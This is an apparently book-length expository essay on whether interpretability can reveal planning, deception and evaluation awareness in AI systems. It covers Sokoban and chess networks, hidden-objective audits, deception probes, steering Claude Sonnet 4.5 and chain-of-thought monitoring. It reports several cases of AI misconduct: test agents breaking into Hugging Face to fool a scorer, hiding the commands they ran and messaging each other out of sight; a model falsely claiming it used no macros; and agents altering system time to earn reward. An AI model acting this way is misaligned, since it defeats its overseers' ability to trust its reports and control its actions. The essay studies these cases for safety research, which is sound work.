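The agent's activations form grids with the same layout as the board, so every square has its own short list of numbers. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict from each square's list which way the agent will next push a box off that square, and from which side the agent will next step onto it. For both, the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. Each probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be able to solve the puzzle on its own. Probes given the board instead of the activations did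 far worse.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed paths from boxes to targets. The researchers could see the agent building several paths at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level the agent started with the obvious route, which was impossible, and then replaced it with a longer one. In another it changed which target a box was heading for. The stricter definition of planning requires this kind of revision. By editing the plans in the agent's activations, they could also steer it into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen.

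In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the algorithm in an agent of the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 grids store paths directly, so researchers can read them without a probe. For example, a high value on a square in one of the "right" grids means a box on that square will go right.

The agent builds a plan in these steps:

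1. Weights that respond to the boxes, the targets and the agent itself start short paths next to them.
2. Other weights extend each path by one square at a time. Those that continue straight on are stronger than those that turn, so the agent tends to turn only when it can't carry on.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extended the path now carry these values back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route grow.
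4. Where paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Some grids hold plans for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, these grids store the second push until the first is over.

Changing the stored paths changed what the agent did. In a test on 10,000 moves, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the grids for box and agent movement, and the agent took an alternative action 88% of the time. When they erased what the 59 path grids had kept from earlier moves, the agent's success rate fell by 58%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 11%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path grids reduced it by 41%, so the number of grids does not explain the difference. They also used their account to improve the agent. It had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The explanations in the rhyme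 studies are not complete enough to allow anything similar.

### Chess networks

Earlier evidence of learned planning came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search procedure written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network by itself on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. They patched activations one square at a time and found that the squares where pieces would land later in the correct sequence had an unusually large effect on the move the network chose. They did not work out the algorithm, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives.

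Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network does consider several sequences of moves. It can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the original tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and argues that the network may look ahead to a good move and still play the one its learned priors favour. So someone monitoring a more dangerous system can't tell what it will do just by finding a plan in its activations.

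AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from its network that appear to go beyond what people already knew. They presented these to four top grandmasters as example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions. The group was small, and knowing a concept differs from having a plan. But the study counters one argument for focusing on language models, that their features are easy to put into words. A network that has never processed a word can hold knowledge that experts lack, and researchers can extract it in a form that people can learn.

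### Horizon, breadth and overseers

The game-playing networks have longer planning horizons than the language models. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict moves more than ten steps away, up to the end of the level, from some of the Sokoban agent's grids. The rhyme studies cover a line of verse at most, and often just the last few words. Moves and words are different units, so the comparison is rough. Most of the language models in these studies are also far smaller than frontier models.

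Language models can plan for a much wider range of tasks. A Sokoban agent can plan only Sokoban moves, whereas a single language model can choose a rhyme, an article or a software tool. However, it doesn't seem to use one general planner for all of them. Maar and colleagues found that the components that carry a rhyme forward contribute little when the model answers a question, and Hanna and Ameisen describe models acquiring planning abilities one common task at a time. Researchers who know where a model plans its rhymes therefore can't assume that it would plan a way past a code reviewer in the same place.

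None of the plans in these experiments includes an overseer. Sokoban has no other characters, the opponent in chess is part of the game, and writing a couplet involves at most a reader. Leela's network takes in a chess position and puts out a move, so it has no way to represent a person who might switch it off. Language models could include an overseer in their plans, because they learn from text full of reviewers, auditors and police officers and can take in a description of the people who supervise their current task.

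These counterexamples don't refute the premise that planning in frontier systems occurs in language models, because a box-pushing network is not a frontier system. But they confirm that planning doesn't require language, as the queen sacrifice suggested. They also weaken the premise about other models, since even a network with no explicit model of the game to search can learn to plan. The argument therefore has to rest on planning across open-ended, real-world domains, where a plan could involve people and the systems they use to keep control. Language models are the strongest candidates for that kind of planning, but so far the evidence of planning inside them is limited to rhymes, grammar and small puzzles.

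### Whether to study planning in smaller networks

Game-playing networks have several advantages for studying how planning works. Researchers can check whether a Sokoban plan solves the level, and can compare what they read in the activations with what the agent does next. The networks are also small enough to examine almost completely. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 grids by hand and could label 75 of them, while Lindsey and colleagues needed 30 million features to explain a fraction of Haiku's behaviour on a minority of prompts. Retraining is also practical, and the main Sokoban findings held in four more agents trained independently.

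The main objection is that the findings may apply only to the games. The Sokoban agent's designers built it with a grid that matches the board, and it stores its plan there, but a language model planning an email has no board. Leela's network is closer in design to a language model because both use attention heads to move information between positions. However, Jenner and colleagues caution that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may reward looking ahead more than most tasks do. If language models plan piecemeal, they may also have no single planning algorithm that could resemble the Sokoban agent's.

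Small networks are still the better place to study how training can produce planning and to test tools meant for larger models. A method for finding hidden plans in a language model could first be tried on a Sokoban agent, where researchers already know the plan and the routes the agent abandoned. If the method missed these, or couldn't tell an abandoned route from the one the agent took, researchers would have little reason to trust it on a frontier model. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because a coding agent's plans could involve a reviewer, and Sokoban has no equivalent.

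## Deception and awareness of being tested

A coding agent whose plan includes a reviewer may try to get a bad change approved by convincing the reviewer that the change is harmless. The safety case includes two claims about this kind of deception. The first is that, in frontier systems, it occurs in language models. The second is that internal methods reveal it where behavioural tests and the model's own text do not.

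### What counts as deception

Deception here means causing a false belief in someone because that belief serves an end. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception in almost the same way in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A system that deceives in this sense acts for the effect on someone's beliefs, so it would do something else if it expected that person to react differently.

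The definition excludes errors. A model that learned the wrong date for a battle will mislead anyone who asks, but the mistake serves no purpose. The definition also excludes role-play when the audience knows it is fiction.

Deception is harder to separate from behaviour that is merely misleading. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but it does so by instinct. Smith and colleagues also describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may have a theory about what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical, because a dog that keeps whining is probably acting out of habit.

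The same test works on AI systems if the researcher changes only what the apparent target of the deception knows. Without such a test, calling a behaviour deceptive is often a guess. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decision. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in harsher language, which the monitor did not detect. It could have planned this, but because the training environment was so narrow, Smith and colleagues would guess that it had learned a reflex.

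Reflexes such as flattery can do real harm, but the definition excludes them because developers can measure them with ordinary tests and train them away. A model that deceives strategically might adapt to those tests.

### A poker program, a robot hand and Cicero

Three older systems show how much of this can happen without a language model, or outside the language model in a system that has one.

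Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019, and it bluffed. It learned by playing against copies of itself, and simple arithmetic explains why that produces bluffs. Suppose a player bets an amount *B* into a pot of *P*, holding either a certain winner or a certain loser. An opponent who calls wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against a strong hand. If a fraction *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding are worth the same when

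*q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, so *q* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*)

One in three pot-sized bets should be a bluff. A player who never bluffed would win little with strong hands, because opponents would fold.

Pluribus represented something close to an observer's beliefs. It tracked how likely it would have been to reach the current point with each hand it might hold, which is what an opponent who knew its strategy would infer about its cards. But it did not adapt to its particular opponents' habits, so it did not represent which of them it could fool. It also contained no neural network, and its programmers could print these probabilities because they had written the procedure that produced them.

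In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human approval. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, a second network learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to score well with that network. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The behaviour persisted because it fooled the human judges. But the controller didn't need to represent the judges, because positions that looked right earned more reward, which is enough to explain the result. Moving the camera during a run would test whether the controller modelled the judges' view, since the hand should then move with the camera. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge, without looking inside the network.

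Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and then all move at once. A planner used the board and the messages so far to predict what every player would do and to choose Cicero's moves. A language model then turned the planned moves into messages. Meta tried to keep the messages consistent with the plans, but in a 2023 survey of AI deception, Peter Park and colleagues described games in which Cicero misled its allies.

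Cicero came closest of the three to representing what other people believed, because its planner predicted how they would act and its messages could change those predictions. But its language model mostly put the planner's results into words. The language model could write a promise that matched the current plan, and the planner might then find a better move and break the promise, so researchers who examined only the language model would have found it sincere.

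None of the three was a frontier system in today's sense. Current frontier systems usually leave the planning to the language model, so the premise that deception occurs in the language model fairly describes them. That would change if developers again attached a language model to a separate planner. The word "deception" can also mislead, because Pluribus and the robot hand both caused false beliefs with little or nothing inside them that a deception detector could find.

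### Searching for a hidden goal

The auditing game is the best-known test of whether people can find a concealed aim inside a language model. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran it for their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the aim of getting high scores from its reward model, a network that rates answers during training in place of a human judge.

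Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version of that model acquired its aim. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as a dislike of telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Marks and colleagues found that their model also acted on biases that training had never rewarded, which suggests a general aim rather than separate habits.

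Four teams who knew nothing about the aim or the training then investigated the model, and three found the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing its aim. The team that failed could talk to the model but didn't have its weights or training data.

That result supports the claim for internal methods less clearly than it seems to, because the successful teams had the data as well as the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents, which replaced the human teams in later work, succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search for a document describing the model's hidden aim, which a developer auditing a new model won't usually have.

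To get around this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built a natural language autoencoder, which uses two copies of the model under study. One turns an activation *h* into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², so the text has to carry much of the information in the activation. They trained the tool on general text without the invented documents. Agents with only this tool and ordinary conversation could find the root cause of the model's behaviour, while a sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help.

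The tool had an advantage over the autoencoder because it began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, and so started with what that model had learned. Its results also depended on where in the model the researchers read activations. When they read them two thirds of the way through instead of just before the middle, the text mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test, and its results are less favourable to internal methods. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and gave its ten best guesses about the implanted behaviour.

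With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, and the target continued them as raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. Steering the models towards honesty did worst, at 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

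Part of the reason is that the agent can find a clue without using it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the autoencoder helped the agent find opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With each of two text-only tools, the agent found it in 15.

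These results count against the premise as it stands, because cleverer questioning found most of what the internal tools found, and did so more often. However, the benchmark favours questioning, because each of its models shows its behaviour under conditions that an auditor can reproduce in conversation. A model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was checking would be harder to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game in which conversation was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly in tests.

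Implanted aims may also differ from any that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so a diffuse aim could be harder to find. Researchers still implant aims because they can score an audit only if they know the right answer. Implanting aims in several ways partly addresses the problem. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method, and nobody knows which method best imitates a future model.

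### Probes that detect lying

Probes take less work than an audit and could run on every response. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained simple probes on Llama 3.3 70B, in one version by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. It then tested them on cases where the model behaved deceptively, such as hiding insider trading from its manager or deliberately underperforming in a safety test. The probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

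The probe would be less useful in practice than those figures suggest. If 100 responses in a million were deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged that it did not perform well enough to be a robust defence.

A high score also doesn't show what the probe has learned. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe on a small Qwen model that separated lies from honest answers perfectly. Trained on lies about geography, it made no mistakes on science or history. But the lies shared a template, and the paper notes that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

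Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that deception probes pick up accidental patterns and raise false alarms on responses that aren't deceptive. One reply to the objection that probes track only the topic is their finding that the choice of instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, which they take as evidence that the probes respond more to deceptive intent than to content. A single universal probe improved the score by only 0.032, while picking the right probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They recommend deciding first which kind of deception to guard against.

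Some of the fragility seems easy to repair. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, traced probe failures in Google's Gemma 3 models to the probes' narrow training data. After training on varied writing styles, the probes averaged about 0.98 on styles not in their training data. Because this result concerns only style, it can't show that a probe trained on models lying on instruction would detect a model lying for its own reasons.

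### Why the examples are in doubt

A deception detector must be tested on cases known with confidence to be deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such cases. Bilal Chughtai, one of Smith's two co-authors, also worked on the probe study.

Role-play makes some tests of deception hard to interpret. In a widely used test of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it added stage directions about its ramrod posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing a story. When asked who would be likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The insider-trading test has a similar weakness, because it tells the model to play a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that reacts to these cases may be detecting fiction. But a convincing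 lie in a story, such as a murder suspect's alibi, may need much of the same processing as a real one.

A prompt can also change what the model takes to be true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. If the prompt had altered the model's beliefs about itself, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. In another test, a user asked Gemma 3 for a fact about viruses, said that the right answer would help to build a weapon, and limited the reply to one letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, an explanation that few deceivers would add.

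This doubt also applies to the model with the hidden 2024 trigger. It may have been acting on reflex, in which case the probes' success with it is only weak evidence that they would work on a model that deceives by choice.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Examples are easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.
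- They could use cases where a model writes out its intention to deceive. Current models usually have to do this to carry out anything complicated, but a detector built on such cases might miss deception that a model doesn't put into words. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what a model computes.
- They could train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check that it had taken hold, and a model trained to hide the belief makes checking harder.
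- They could study agents doing realistic work, whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about this, although real incidents have many possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues don't rule out that a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. They argue that nobody could demonstrate this, and a company would want a demonstration before it paused a product on a probe's evidence. They also accept that a detector with any signal could be useful, for example to pick out transcripts for closer study. Someone who asks a model whether it has just lied also needs the same labelled examples to know how far to trust the answer, so the lack of examples weakens the evidence for internal methods without giving behavioural tests an advantage.

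### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Evaluation awareness can spoil a test even if the model deceives nobody. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains the most detailed experiment on it. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model, and this was Anthropic's first to include tests based on mechanistic interpretability.

One set of tests put Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting records that would incriminate it. It misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Sonnet 4, did so in about 11%. But in more than 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When Anthropic compared the finished model with a version from earlier in training, features for fake and fictional content were among those whose activity on such tests had increased the most.

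The researchers then suppressed 14 activation patterns that might represent this awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these four, they took the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario", then subtracted those at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Steering against this difference at every token pushed the model towards treating the situation as real.

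*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this work as its motivating example. The team says misalignment rose from 0% to roughly 8%. The system card supports both numbers, but the second is the largest effect. Suppressing the most effective patterns produced misbehaviour in 8% to 9% of scenarios, which is still below Sonnet 4's rate. Suppressing most of the others produced it in 1% to 5% of scenarios or not at all. Choosing the highest of 14 results from only 100 scenarios tends to overstate the effect.

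The effect of steering also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned that it was in a test, and steering increased the number of bad actions from zero to one or a few. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the same scenarios. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and it did not misbehave at any level of steering tested. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour.

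Steering's side effects are the main reason for doubt. In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files. After steering, it deleted them without reasoning about it in writing, which was unusual when it misbehaved in such scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may simply have damaged the model's reasoning. The researchers also set the steering strength by hand, looking for the largest effect that left the text coherent.

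As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen features of the same size. This caused no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to cause it. The control is weaker evidence about the patterns from pairs of prompts, because their sizes varied, and one of those patterns was responsible for the deleted files. It also can't rule out that a pattern mixes awareness of testing with something like a tendency to behave ethically. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because the prompts didn't mention good or bad conduct.

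Unsteered behaviour provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. In 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, the features for fake and fictional content distinguished good conduct from bad slightly better than chance, even where the model hadn't mentioned a test.

None of this requires deception. A model that says it is being tested isn't hiding its awareness, and Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might merely remind the model of its principles. The experiment is still good evidence that internal methods can correct a behavioural test, because the transcripts alone couldn't have shown how the model would act if it believed the scenarios were real. Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5, which it judged to be better aligned than its earlier models. It also called for more realistic tests and recommended examining models' internals as a standard part of testing before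 release.

### Audits of later models

Anthropic's researchers also used natural language autoencoders to investigate behaviour that looked dishonest during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. They had asked the model to solve a sum with a software tool and rigged the tool to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The autoencoder's text referred to deception only at the point where the model wrote its answer, so they concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive. Tracing the features that led to the answer confirmed that the model had relied on its own earlier calculation. This internal evidence made the incident look less serious, and such evidence is useful when behaviour could be either scheming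 or confusion.

The same audit showed how such findings can help researchers trace a behavior to its cause. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had decided, on little evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language.

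A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview fits the definition of deception more closely. The model was told to do a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands, but it used one and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The autoencoder's text described this as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, while the model's written output contained no such reasoning. Anyone who checked the script could have seen that the line was false, but the internal evidence adds a possible purpose.

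That evidence needs checking, because the text these autoencoders produce contains made-up details. For the rhyme about the rabbit, for instance, it mentioned lines that weren't in the prompt. General themes are more often right than specifics, and a claim is more credible if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the text as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

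They also used it to measure evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the text for any of them referred to a test. By that measure, the model was aware in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned testing. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged 2, both about designing evaluations.

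No one can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. The percentages mean little, since counting more tokens would raise them. On a blackmail test, the method detected less awareness than the model had stated openly, because the 50 tokens mostly missed the passage where it said so.

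A developer could instead ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might prompt the model to reach a conclusion it hadn't reached before, and that a deceptive model might not answer truthfully. Their results are the best support so far for the claim that examining a model's internals reveals what its text leaves out, though they concern awareness much more than deception and come from Anthropic's study of its own models.

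The need for such methods is growing. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

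## Acting through text and the chain of thought

A language model produces text, so it can affect anything outside a conversation only if other software acts on what it writes. The safety case counts that software as part of the frontier system. But the text is also a record, which often includes the model's reasons for acting. If people can read those reasons, they may have less need to study activations.

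### How text becomes action

An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads all the text so far before writing again. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent why last night's backup failed.

1. The model writes a command to show the end of the backup log. The program runs it and returns the line "disk full".
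2. The model writes a command to list the largest folders. The result shows that a folder of old test files takes up most of the disk.
3. The model writes a command to delete that folder. The program deletes it, and the model tells the owner that tonight's backup should work.

The third command could do real harm if the folder held the only copy of something. The model wrote a line of text, as it did for the other two commands, and this one was riskier only because the program had permission to delete files. Developers can add a check before commands run, such as having a second model review them or requiring the owner to approve deletions.

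A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought before it acts, for example "These files look unused, so deleting them is safe." The program doesn't run this text, but the model can use it when it writes the command. A saved transcript can therefore include this reasoning along with the commands and their results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a test called ExploitGym. The test measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, which an agent proves by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

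Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck searched their environment for another way to pass, and found that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed there.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded private code. OpenAI detected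 suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in on 20 July. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They therefore set out to fool the scorer, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not checking transcripts this way, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

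This is the strongest real-world evidence that safety-relevant cognition in frontier systems occurs in language models. The agents reasoned about an outcome they wanted and an obstacle in the way, and they organised their work around both. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the group. They also recognised that they were breaking the rules. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

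The incident is weaker evidence of scheming against people. The overseer the agents planned around was mostly an automated scorer, and both reports found little reasoning about how to deceive humans. METR's clearest examples were the harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious changes at Hugging Face. Cheating on a test also differs from having a lasting aim to escape control.

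The agents' behavior also depended on the system around the model. OpenAI later measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same test. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial coding product could cut this tendency to less than 1% of its original level. Someone who studied only the model's weights would miss this difference.

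### Which evidence explained the agents' conduct

METR worked mainly from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. It used the messages to establish who had worked with whom and on what, and the chains of thought to identify the agents' motives. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR had an AI system label every motive it could find in their reasoning. The system found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21.

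OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and final outputs from millions of past runs to find where the behaviour came from. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had also been leaving notes for one another since May, when an agent that was missing a file wrote a message asking others to upload it.

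Both explanations therefore rest on written reasoning, messages and recorded actions, not on activations. METR couldn't ask the research model new questions. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The transcripts were not fully reliable, because agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The chains of thought were more reliable in this respect. OpenAI describes the models as "highly explicit" in their reasoning about such tricks, and METR found no agent that reasoned about manipulating its own chain of thought to fool the scorer.

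The record was also too long for people to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so METR relied on agents to analyze it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, they played down a plainly deceptive act. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but is not confident that it would have noticed any.

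The two reports also disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while METR concludes that they cared more about the scorer. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail. An agent's stated reason for joining is text that may or may not describe what caused it to join.

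### Two ways the argument can go wrong

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, a program that reads text would have been enough to give warning, and interpretability would have added little. That counts against the premise that internal methods reveal what behavioural tests and the model's own text do not.

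If dangerous thinking is instead not written down, researchers can't find it by relying on the fact that a language model acts through text. The thinking is somewhere in the activations, as it would be in a chess network. Language models might still be the most dangerous systems, but their use of text would no longer make them a special case.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research groups, makes the best argument that reading is enough. A transformer computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers allow has to pass some of its results through written tokens. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory for hard tasks, and a model needs it whether or not anyone reads it. This fits the finding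 that GPT-5.4 could plan at most seven steps ahead before writing anything.

Korbak and colleagues also call this opportunity "fragile". Training that rewards only right answers could make the reasoning less readable, and training that penalises bad thoughts could teach a model to leave them out. New model designs might not need written reasoning at all. The openness of the agents at Hugging Face may also depend on how OpenAI trained them. METR suggests that, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, the agents may have ignored the risk of anyone reading their reasoning.

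OpenAI's claim about its monitor also benefits from hindsight, because the company expanded its monitoring after learning what had gone wrong. People had already seen some of the signs. An internal team noticed message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Neither activations nor a better monitor would have helped unless someone was prepared to act on the warning.

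### How often models disclose their reasons

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought discloses what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For hints that would be improper to use, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%.

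These rates matter more for clearing a model than for catching one. If a model discloses a bad reason with probability *d* each time it acts on it, the chance that at least one of *n* transcripts discloses it is

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

provided the transcripts are independent. With *d* = 0.2, a single transcript will usually look innocent, but ten will give the model away 89% of the time. Disclosure can be much rarer than that, however. Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. In five of them, the models learned to use the hint almost every time and mentioned it in under 2% of cases. At that rate, ten transcripts would reveal the cheating only 18% of the time.

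The main weakness of these experiments is that the hints were so easy to use that a model could copy the answer without writing out any reasoning. In a 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, models had much more trouble hiding their reasoning from a monitor when the harmful task was too hard to do without written reasoning. The attack on Hugging Face took hundreds of agents days of work, the kind of activity that written reasoning should reveal. The decision to join the attack was much simpler, and an agent could have made it before writing down any reason.

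All of these results come from older models, and newer models may be harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, had become less monitorable. Such a model may more easily evade a monitor that worked on earlier ones.

### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without words. An ordinary model ends each step by choosing a token and discarding most of the information in its final activations. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), by Shibo Hao and colleagues, describes a model called Coconut that instead feeds its final activations back in as the next input, several times, before it resumes generating text.

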